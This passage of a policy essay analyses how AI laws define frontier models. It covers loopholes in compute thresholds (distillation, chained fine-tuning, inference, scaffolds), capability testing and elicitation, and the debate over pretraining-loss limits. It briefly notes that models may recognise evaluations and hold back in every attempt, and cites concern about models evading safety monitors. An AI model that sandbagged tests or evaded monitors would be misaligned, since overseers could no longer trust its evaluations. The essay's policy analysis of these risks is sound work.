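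The EU has since taken the opposite approach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set out what counts as training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including the compute used to train any existing weights that they merge or build on. This covers a model whose original training and later expansion each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. However, the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation "need not be included".

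The compute the teacher used to write the student's training data does count, including for text the developer threw away, unless the data is public. This limits developers, but only loosely. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. Writing a trillion tokens for the student takes 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP. With the student's own training, the total is 4.6 × 10^23, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The developer would have to discard about 24 of every 25 texts before the student crossed it. If the developer published the data, only the student's own training would count.

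A developer who distils its own model may still have duties for the student if the student counts as a version of the teacher. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. A regulator could use this to argue that the student is covered, while the developer could answer that the student had its own main training run. The guidelines don't settle the point.

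### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to cover distillation explicitly. The original law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The law defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

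This is close to an AI version of the drug analogue law, and it does not cover toy models. But it would have missed the third test case by a wide margin. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 6 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $40,000. The $5 million floor would buy about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the example model's entire training run used.

The clause had other gaps. It covered supervised learning, so a developer could have argued that it didn't apply to reinforcement learning in which the large model graded the small one's attempts. The large model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were not, and someone who buys a model's output over the internet may have no way of finding out whether that model was. The law's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

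New York removed the distillation clause within months. Lawmakers passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that they amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains this common arrangement. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, also removed the $100 million cost condition, which left New York with California's definition.

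The public argument was about the rewrite as a whole. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had been urging the state to follow California more closely. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, blamed the rewrite on pressure from "Big Tech and VC bullies" in a post quoted in Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss details and said the governor decides on the merits.

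Lapowsky gives the most specific account of the distillation clause in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, an article based on anonymous sources. The clause's drafters wanted the law to apply to companies such as China's DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models on the output of larger ones. One source said, "They just let China off the hook."

So New York probably dropped the clause because California's law didn't have one, not because anyone had shown that it wouldn't work. An advantage of matching California is that companies can run one compliance programme for both states, and Cooley thinks the two laws are similar enough for that. But New York gave up the only American clause on distilled frontier models before anyone had learned much from it.

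Congress is treating distillation as theft. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation supports the bill with changes. It warns that a distilled model may keep a frontier model's capabilities but lose its safeguards, and it objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. That definition would not suit a safety threshold, because a company that distils its own model, or has permission to distil someone else's, breaches no terms, and the small model is just as capable as one distilled without permission.

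### Modified copies

California's vetoed SB 1047 had the broadest clause, a definition of "covered model derivative" that Pistillo and Villalobos quote. The term included copies of a covered model that were unmodified, changed in ways other than fine-tuning, fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, or "combined with other software". Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more produced a new covered model.

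The bill's clause on other software would have covered scaffolds, which no compute count can do. It would also have covered nearly every product built on a covered model, from a hacking agent to a recipe app, so its usefulness depends on the duties that come with it. Its main limit was that every derivative needed a covered parent, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations stayed outside the bill whatever anyone attached to it. A distilled model is also hard to call a "copy", although Pistillo and Villalobos think the clause could have included some reused models. In his veto message, Governor Newsom questioned whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations at all.

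The EU's rule for modified models is narrower and more exact. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, so does the new one, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, notes that the rule doesn't apply to the original provider, whose later training always counts as part of the same model.

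The Commission deliberately set the one-third threshold high. It accepts that few modifications meet it today and calls the rule forward-looking. The threshold is more than twice the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. It is also above the roughly 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's compute used for the training that made it a reasoning model. A firm that added similar training to someone else's model would therefore not become a provider by this measure, although the model's abilities could change a lot.

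### A chain of three firms

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, three times the EU threshold. Three firms then fine-tune it in turn, each starting from the previous firm's version and adding 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Firm | Compute added | Share of the 3 × 10^25 original | Share of the version it started from | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
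| First | 0.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 30% | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Second | 0.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 23% | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Third | 0.9 × 10^25 | 30% | 19% | 5.7 × 10^25 |

Firms that modify a model in succession can together add 90 percent of the original compute without any one of them adding a third. This is true whether "the original model" means the first release or the version each firm started from. The guidelines have no clause for adding up the compute used by successive modifiers.

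The European Commission sets the line where it does partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The combined effect of changes by three firms that the provider has never dealt with is no easier to foresee, so the rule's own reasoning suggests that someone should be responsible for it.

The guidelines offer several ways to apply the rules to this chain of firms. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still find that the third firm's version had changed significantly. If the firms were working together, it could treat them as a consortium, whose coordinator is usually the provider. If they were acting for the original developer, their work would count as the developer's own. These options would help against deliberate evasion if the Commission could prove the arrangement, but three unconnected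 firms would remain outside the rules.

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the line at a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each of the three firms used nearly three times that much, so each would become a provider. The chain therefore stays outside the rule only if the original developer disclosed its compute or enough information to estimate it.

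Estimates add more uncertainty because the guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way. If the original model took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP rather than the reported 3 × 10^25, the first firm added 36 percent and exceeded the threshold without knowing it.

One fix would be to add up the compute used for all changes since the last version that had a provider, and compare the total with the compute used for that version. The second firm would then become a provider, because the total added is 60 percent, and the count would start again from its version at 4.8 × 10^25. This requires every firm to publish how much compute it used. It also puts the whole burden on the firm that crosses the line, which may have added very little. Excusing firms below some minimum share would be fairer, but then a long chain of very small changes would never produce a new provider.

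The same chain totals 5.7 × 10^25, which is below the American states' threshold of 10^26. If every number doubles, the total is 1.14 × 10^26 and the wording of the laws starts to matter. New York's count includes later training that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. The third firm could say that this covers only its own fine-tuning, not the other firms', which lowers the count to 7.8 × 10^25. It could also argue that it is not a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the firm itself used only 1.8 × 10^25. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists a similar condition for California.

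Cooley sensibly advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. Under this wording, though, a firm that makes a modest change to someone else's model has a good case that it doesn't. The condition protects the thousands of people who fine-tune large open-weight models for ordinary purposes, but it also allows a chain of modifications by different firms to produce a frontier model whose final version has no frontier developer under the law.

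### Counting inference

None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's comparison imposes a duty based on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting a model's extra inference into equivalent training compute and adding it to the count. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference per request can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute, after which the benefit usually levels off. But in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference makes up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction.

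On that estimate, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 3 × 10^26, which is three times the American threshold. Suppose one customer asks it for a 1,000-token summary and another lets it work on a problem for a million tokens. The proposed rule would treat it as a 3 × 10^24 FLOP model for the first customer and a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model for the second. Both customers are using the same parameters, so the law would have to specify whose use determines the model's status.

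Each way of choosing which inference to count has a serious drawback. Adding up all of a model's inference would measure its popularity. Averaging across requests would hide the few long jobs that matter most. The longest run a provider allows is a better measure, since the provider controls it, but a customer can save the results of one session and continue in another. Open-weight models have no such limit. Ansari notes that recording individual requests also raises privacy problems that recording training runs does not.

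The proposal also needs a better baseline. Pistillo and Villalobos say they measure inference per request, but their "optimal" figure for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is 10^11 FLOP, which is roughly what such a model uses for a single token. An ordinary reply of 1,000 tokens would use about a thousand times that, and the rule would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. Their worked example also contains a smaller error, calling an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 three orders of magnitude when it is four.

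More recent data supports the general size of the trade. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published test results for models of different sizes. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. With a tenth of the training compute, models needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

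Ruiloba Portilla says that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders, so extra inference is a somewhat better substitute for training than the article suggests. The difference would matter in a statute, because a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 135 times its normal inference to count as a 10^26 model at the 1.4 rate, but about 60 times at the 1.2 rate.

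No single conversion rate would be right for every task. The article compares two OpenAI open-weight models, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On a scientific coding test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens, but on a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. Gains flattened in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. Both findings favor training thresholds, although the data covers only single runs, not repeated attempts with the best answer selected.

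Rules can fairly easily count the inference a developer uses to generate training data for its next model, because it happens in one place before release and the developer knows how much compute it used. The EU guidelines already include this compute if the data stays private. It may become more important, because cheaper inference makes it easier to improve a model by training it on its own best outputs. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability has been falling about 73-fold a year.

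### Lower thresholds and moving ones

A simpler way to allow for inference and scaffolds is to leave a margin. If lawmakers are worried about what a 10^26 model can do without add-ons, and think that add-ons can match up to a 100-fold increase in training compute, they can set the threshold at 10^24 and count only training. Nobody then has to monitor users or agree on a conversion rate. The law would also cover models that nobody will ever enhance, but that seems better than counting inference if the threshold only decides which models get a closer look.

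The burden of lowering a compute threshold would depend on how far it was lowered. At the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Hundreds of models were above 10^23. The numbers will be higher now. A 10^24 run costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which many universities and startups can afford, so a threshold at that level would have to impose only light duties.

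MIRI's proposed treaty sets much lower thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. It also has a separate limit of 10^23 for training done after the main run. If DeepSeek-R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and about 20 percent of that came after pre-training, its later training used roughly 7 × 10^23. That adds little to the total but is seven times MIRI's separate limit. Even without a ban, a disclosure law could use such a limit to identify heavily retrained models well below the main threshold.

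A threshold that is lowered once will still become outdated, so a statute could make it fall automatically. If a 10^26 threshold halved every nine months, it would reach 10^25 after two and a half years and 10^24 after five. Developers would know the schedule in advance, but it would depend on a guess about progress, and any error in that guess would grow over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every six months, then after three years it would have fallen 64-fold and the threshold only 16-fold, so the threshold would be four times too high.

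For that reason, a schedule works better as a default that an agency can correct. The statute has to allow such corrections. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. New York has part of such an arrangement. Its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and from 2028 a new office there must report every year on any changes the law needs. The department could perhaps decide how to count a chain of modifiers, but it probably couldn't lower the 10^26 figure, because that is in the statute.

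Lowering the training-compute threshold limits evasion only by forcing developers who want to stay under it to start with a model trained with less compute, whether they then wrap that model in software or distil another model into it.

### The four test cases

The table shows how each repair applies to the four cases. The first, second and fourth cases use the example model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as the base.

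| Repair | Agent software around the model | Ten firms adding 1% each | Distilled model of 6 × 10^22 | Private user's combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding later training, as in California and New York | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| EU guidelines | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless it counts as a version of its teacher | Missed |
| SB 1047's derivatives | Missed, because the base model wasn't covered | Missed for the same reason | Doubtful, because it isn't a copy | Missed |
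| New York's former distillation clause | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Missed, because it cost too little | Doesn't apply |
| Covering every student of a covered teacher | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Covered | Doesn't apply |
| Counting inference | Covered if it runs for long enough | Missed at normal use | Covered only at very heavy use | Covered on paper |
| Threshold of 10^24 | Original developer covered | Original developer covered | Missed | Original developer covered |

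SB 1047 would treat the agent case differently if the base model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the clause on other software would then apply to the finished agent. For smaller base models, only the lower threshold and the inference count make any difference. The lower threshold puts duties on the company that trained the model, which may not be the one that built the agent.

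The ten small modifications are the hardest to cover with a rule that counts training compute. Together they add 10 percent, which is below both the EU's one-third threshold and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent threshold. A rule strict enough to cover them would also cover a large share of all fine-tuning.

The loophole with the clearest repair is distillation. A law can cover a student model if its teacher was covered and the two have similar abilities. New York's law did this, but the repair would also remove the cost floor that exempted cheap models. Someone would then have to test whether the abilities are similar, so the rule would no longer depend on compute alone.

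In the private user's case, a lower threshold can only impose duties on the original developer before it releases the weights. Counting inference compute would technically cover the user's long run too, but nobody else has a record of that run.

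## Can a law test what the assembled system can do?

A law can also base its threshold on what a model can do instead of how many operations were used to train it. Under a capability threshold, extra duties apply once a model can do a named dangerous thing with whatever tools and software the testers give it. Because the scaffold is part of the test, there is no need to work out how much training compute it is worth. However, someone must decide what to attach to the model, how hard to try to get it to show the ability, and which of many thousands of models to test.

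### From a threat to a decision

AI companies have written thresholds of this kind since 2023. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an early version. If a developer's model failed a test, the developer would pause some of its work, and competitors would pause similar work, until they had suitable precautions in place. Company policies dropped the joint pause but still tied decisions to test results.

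To test for hacking ability, for example, a developer starts with a threat, such as a small criminal group with no expert hackers breaking into a utility's network. It works out what the group would need a model to do and picks a test that approximates that task, such as AISI's simulated network attack. It then decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It also sets an alert level somewhat below the ability it is worried about. If the model reaches that level, the developer has to decide whether to add safeguards, protect the parameters better or hold back the release.

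A mistake at any step can invalidate the result. No model finished AISI's simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a company that capped its test at 10 million would have found every model safe.

The safety margin is the distance between the alert level and the dangerous level. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is roughly the compute that an equally capable model would have needed without later improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase. A model just below the alert level at one test would have about one-sixth of the dangerous amount, and by the next test it could have four-sixths. That would leave a factor of 1.5 for anything the testers had overlooked.

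A scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5 would use up that remainder, and most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. If someone published one of those just before the next test, the model could be at about 3.3 times the dangerous level (5 × 4/6). The comparison is rough because a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to hacking. Anthropic also planned tests every three months to catch better tools and fine-tuning. Still, a margin sized for the growth of training runs can be much too small for add-ons.

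### What a test must include

The three largest American developers and the EU have each specified what testers should attach to a model. The EU's version is in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The companies revise their policies often, and the table uses the 2025 wording.

| Document | What the test must include | What triggers another test |
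| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A version without safety training, with basic fine-tuning for tool use and fewer refusals. Testers also consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The best scaffolds available at the time, the highest settings and a version that rarely refuses. Fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the parameters | New frontier models, much stronger agents, major changes in access, and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains |
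| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other additions, to approximate the systems people are likely to build | Regular rounds, with more frequent ones if fast progress makes the margin inadequate |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches likely misusers, and the tools and scaffolds of planned uses | Material changes in training, tools, inference compute or use. The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months |

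Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on periodic risk reports.

None of these documents specifies a scaffold or a token budget. OpenAI's "best" is more demanding than Google DeepMind's "appropriate", but each developer judges whether it has met its own standard. That judgement can greatly change the result. AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon for hacking rose about sevenfold with a larger token budget, and a developer could defend either budget as appropriate.

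The EU Code deals most directly with add-ons after release. A developer may have to update its report when the model gains new tools or more inference compute, even if its parameters haven't changed. A law could sensibly combine this kind of trigger with a six-month deadline, because the trigger depends on the developer noticing the change and considering it material, while the deadline applies regardless.

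In California, company policies already have some legal force, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues describes this as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It lists the frameworks' level of detail among the choices California still has to make. If a company only has to promise to test with suitable scaffolding, a verifier has very little to check.

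The company can also change what a test result requires it to do. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI's duties could therefore change because of what a competitor did, even if its own model's ability stayed the same.

### Why a pass proves little

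A successful test shows that the model can do at least that much, but an unsuccessful one may only show that the testers didn't try hard enough or were unlucky. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts, as in the earlier example, a test of ten attempts will miss the ability about 60 percent of the time. Testers would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, even if they already had the right scaffold.

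Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure. They distinguish it from mitigation failure, in which the developer finds the ability but can't control it. They add that missing an ability can become more serious as models grow more capable. Overlooking half of what a weak model can do may not matter much, but the same error matters a lot with a model close to a dangerous level.

Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects coming models to become more aware of evaluation and training. Giving a model more attempts wouldn't help much if it held back in all of them.

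If a law imposes duties only when a test reveals an ability, developers benefit from weak testing. The law can remove that benefit by imposing the duties unless the developer shows that a serious effort failed to reveal the ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this second approach for its own thresholds. The law still has to state how much effort is enough, because nobody can show that no scaffold will ever bring out an ability.

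### Testing for an actor with stated resources

Goemans and colleagues suggest a way to set that amount. They call a model's absolute ceiling an increasingly elusive target, and observe that developers are moving towards the narrower question of what someone with given resources could elicit in a given time. A legislature might specify a competent programmer with $50,000, three months and every published scaffold, but no classified data. Testers could attempt elicitation under those conditions, and an auditor could check whether they had.

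The computing for these tests would cost little compared with training the model. If each hacking attempt takes seven hours on one H100 chip, as estimated earlier, a thousand attempts would cost about $21,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Training the example model cost about $4.2 million at the prices Heim and Koessler used. Real inference is less efficient than the estimate assumes, and skilled testers cost more than chips, but a developer with the money to train the model can also afford to imitate an attacker with modest resources.

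Imitating a government is harder. The state-sponsored group that built a hacking system around Claude Code had far more than $50,000, and some states hold data that no developer can get. Choosing which actor to imitate is therefore a political decision about which attackers a developer has to plan for. The choice might reasonably differ by threat, with a larger budget for testing abilities that could kill many people.

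The stated budget will become outdated too. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of an attack falls 73-fold a year, but much of that fall comes from using newer models, so the cost with one fixed model will fall more slowly. It will still fall, because published scaffolds save their users money. If a criminal group needed $200,000 last year to develop an agent and can download an equivalent today, an actor with $50,000 can now carry out the same attack with the same model.

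This is why Goemans and colleagues add monitoring after release. They accept that developers may not be able to foresee every capability that others will elicit from a model. Developers would watch agent benchmark leaderboards and sites such as GitHub and Reddit for new techniques, exchange information about attackers, and reassess released models when something important appears. Developers could also work with national security agencies on tests that use restricted data, though the results may not generalise to other data.

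Forecasting could help cover the period between tests. It is most promising for inference compute, where performance rises fairly regularly, so a developer could leave a margin for a predicted rise in token budgets. Scaffolds are harder to forecast because a new design can improve performance suddenly, and a developer would mostly have to guess the effect of one nobody has invented. For restricted data, there isn't even a reliable estimate of how much it improves performance now.

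Monitoring is much more useful for a model that the developer still hosts. If a new scaffold makes such a model dangerous, the developer can block the scaffold, add safeguards or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer can warn people and tell the government, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The test before release therefore has to be more demanding for open-weight models. It has to include fine-tuning and leave a larger margin for later discoveries.

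### Which models to test first

A test of this kind takes weeks of skilled work, and almost all of the many thousands of modified models are harmless. Regulators need a quick and simple way to decide which models to test, and training compute still works well for that.

The filter has to be low, since one at 10^26 operations would miss some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026. A filter of 10^24 would have covered fewer than 40 organisations at the end of 2024. Even if it would now cover several times as many, a regulator could ask them all to run a short automated test with a standard scaffold.

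Only models that did well on the short test would go through full elicitation. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly used a preliminary assessment to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. The developer of a mediocre model that crossed a low compute threshold would lose only a few days to the short test. If the law instead imposed full duties on every model above the threshold, the same developer would need lawyers and auditors.

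Some capable models, especially distilled ones, will still be below any practical compute filter. The law needs other ways to select them, such as testing every model distilled from one that reached an alert level, or letting a regulator require tests of a model whose public results look unusually good.

### The proposal to use pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is another candidate for the filter. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare models by how well they predict text, and use the measure in shared safety standards. If a model gives probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears in a text, p₂ to the second and so on, its loss over N tokens is

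loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that number. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent, and the later model about 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

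He proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would account for improvements in pretraining algorithms.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the data and the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss on its own would be a poor limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which he compared using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

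| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The differences come largely from reinforcement learning. The size of a gap depends on how the index's designers built the scale, but the order of the models is enough for Kaplan's argument.

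Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly concludes that nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between the two models. The graph may understate that difference, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and may not have corrected for this.

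Kaplan says loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too. A filter based on loss would therefore raise few false alarms but miss many capable models, which is the wrong trade-off for a filter. It also can't detect add-ons, and Pachocki acknowledges in a post that even step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

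The measure is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z can still be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one. An auditor would notice that, but to catch subtler changes, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes train the model further to recover hidden ability.

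Comparing companies is difficult even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 230. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 325, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and the second looks close to Pachocki's next window. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.23 for both. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment would be easy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce a shared test text without much trouble. This problem is much easier to fix than the missing reinforcement learning.

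Kaplan's last objection is that a limit only on pretraining will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from what people intended. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a related worry from Anthropic, that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused until someone relaxes the limit, breaks it or steals the methods.

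Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, whether it can evade safety monitors, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Outside auditors working inside the labs would check the figures. He and Pachocki disagree less than some headlines suggest. Pachocki had already asked for "other measurements" but left them open, and Kaplan proposed some. Larsen and colleagues also list the neglect of later training among four problems that Pachocki himself named.

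Larsen and colleagues support even a simple loss limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, but they prefer other ways to slow development. They think current pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. That possibility is a serious weakness in a limit meant to slow the leading labs. Loss could still be a useful second filter alongside compute in a disclosure law, because it would catch efficiently pretrained models that fall below the compute threshold. Kaplan's ability score would catch more, but someone would again have to decide which scaffold and budget the testers use.

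### Letting a regulator choose

A legislature can also let officials decide model by model. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
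- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy, its adaptability and the tools it has access to
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of end-users

The mention of tools lets the Commission consider part of the assembled system that a count of operations misses, and the Commission can act without first rewriting the threshold. However, it has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a "high-impact" model, and the Act defines high impact by comparison with the most advanced models. A cheap hacking agent that matches last year's most advanced models might let many more people do harm and still not qualify on its capabilities. The Commission would then have to rely on the agent's impact, but the listed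 measures of reach count customers, so they would be of little use for assessing the harm a few malicious users could do.

The US government acted faster in 2026, and with much less law to support it. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article. Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) calls the export ban abrupt. The government then revoked the licensing requirement, according to Ubergizmo's *US Lifts Export Restrictions On Anthropic Mythos And Fable Models*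 (2026), and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Such a system can respond within days and doesn't depend on how a developer made its model, so a company can't escape it by staying under a numerical threshold. But companies can't easily prepare for it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reports similar criticism from Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two policy analysts who called the action an escalation of government intervention.

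The episode is weak evidence that officials would catch systems that thresholds miss. Mythos and Fable were Anthropic's largest models, so a compute threshold may well have covered them. They also belonged to a prominent company that could withdraw them on request. Nobody has yet shown that a government would notice a small model with an unusually good scaffold, or could do much about it once people had downloaded it.

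Published criteria would keep some of the speed and remove much of the arbitrariness. The law could let a regulator order a test immediately on reasonable suspicion, but require it to have a result judged against a stated standard before imposing lasting duties. The developer would then know what it had to disprove, and if it had been designated by mistake, it would lose the time the test took.

### The four test cases

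A good capability test would account for a firm wrapping a model in agent software, provided the law selected that model for testing. If the filter were set at 10^24 operations, the example model's developer would have to test it with the scaffolds and running time that a plausible user could afford. If a different firm later built a much better agent, the result would be out of date until monitoring or a scheduled retest updated it.

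Whether a test would capture what the chain of ten fine-tuning firms can build depends on the budget in the elicitation standard. Each firm adds 1 percent of the original compute, which costs about $42,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the whole chain costs about $420,000. A test that simulates an actor with $50,000 would cover one firm's work but not all ten. Yet once the ninth firm publishes its version, the tenth gets all the earlier work for free. The original developer could allow for this by testing with a larger fine-tuning budget before release, and a regulator could test the latest version directly if its public results improved sharply.

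The distilled model is the easiest to judge once someone tests it, because it either has the dangerous ability or doesn't, regardless of its compute count or its teacher model. OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. But at 6 × 10^22 operations, the student is below every filter discussed here, so a law would have to require a test based on the teacher's result. That is a small burden when one developer trains both models, since the developer already has the test and knows what to look for.

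No official will test the private user's combination. Only a test done before the developer releases the parameters can count, and it can include public tools, fine-tuning and a realistic amount of computing time. It can't include the user's specialist data if the developer has never seen it. Monitoring may later reveal that others have built something similar, which would help the police or whoever has to defend against it, but the user would still have the model.

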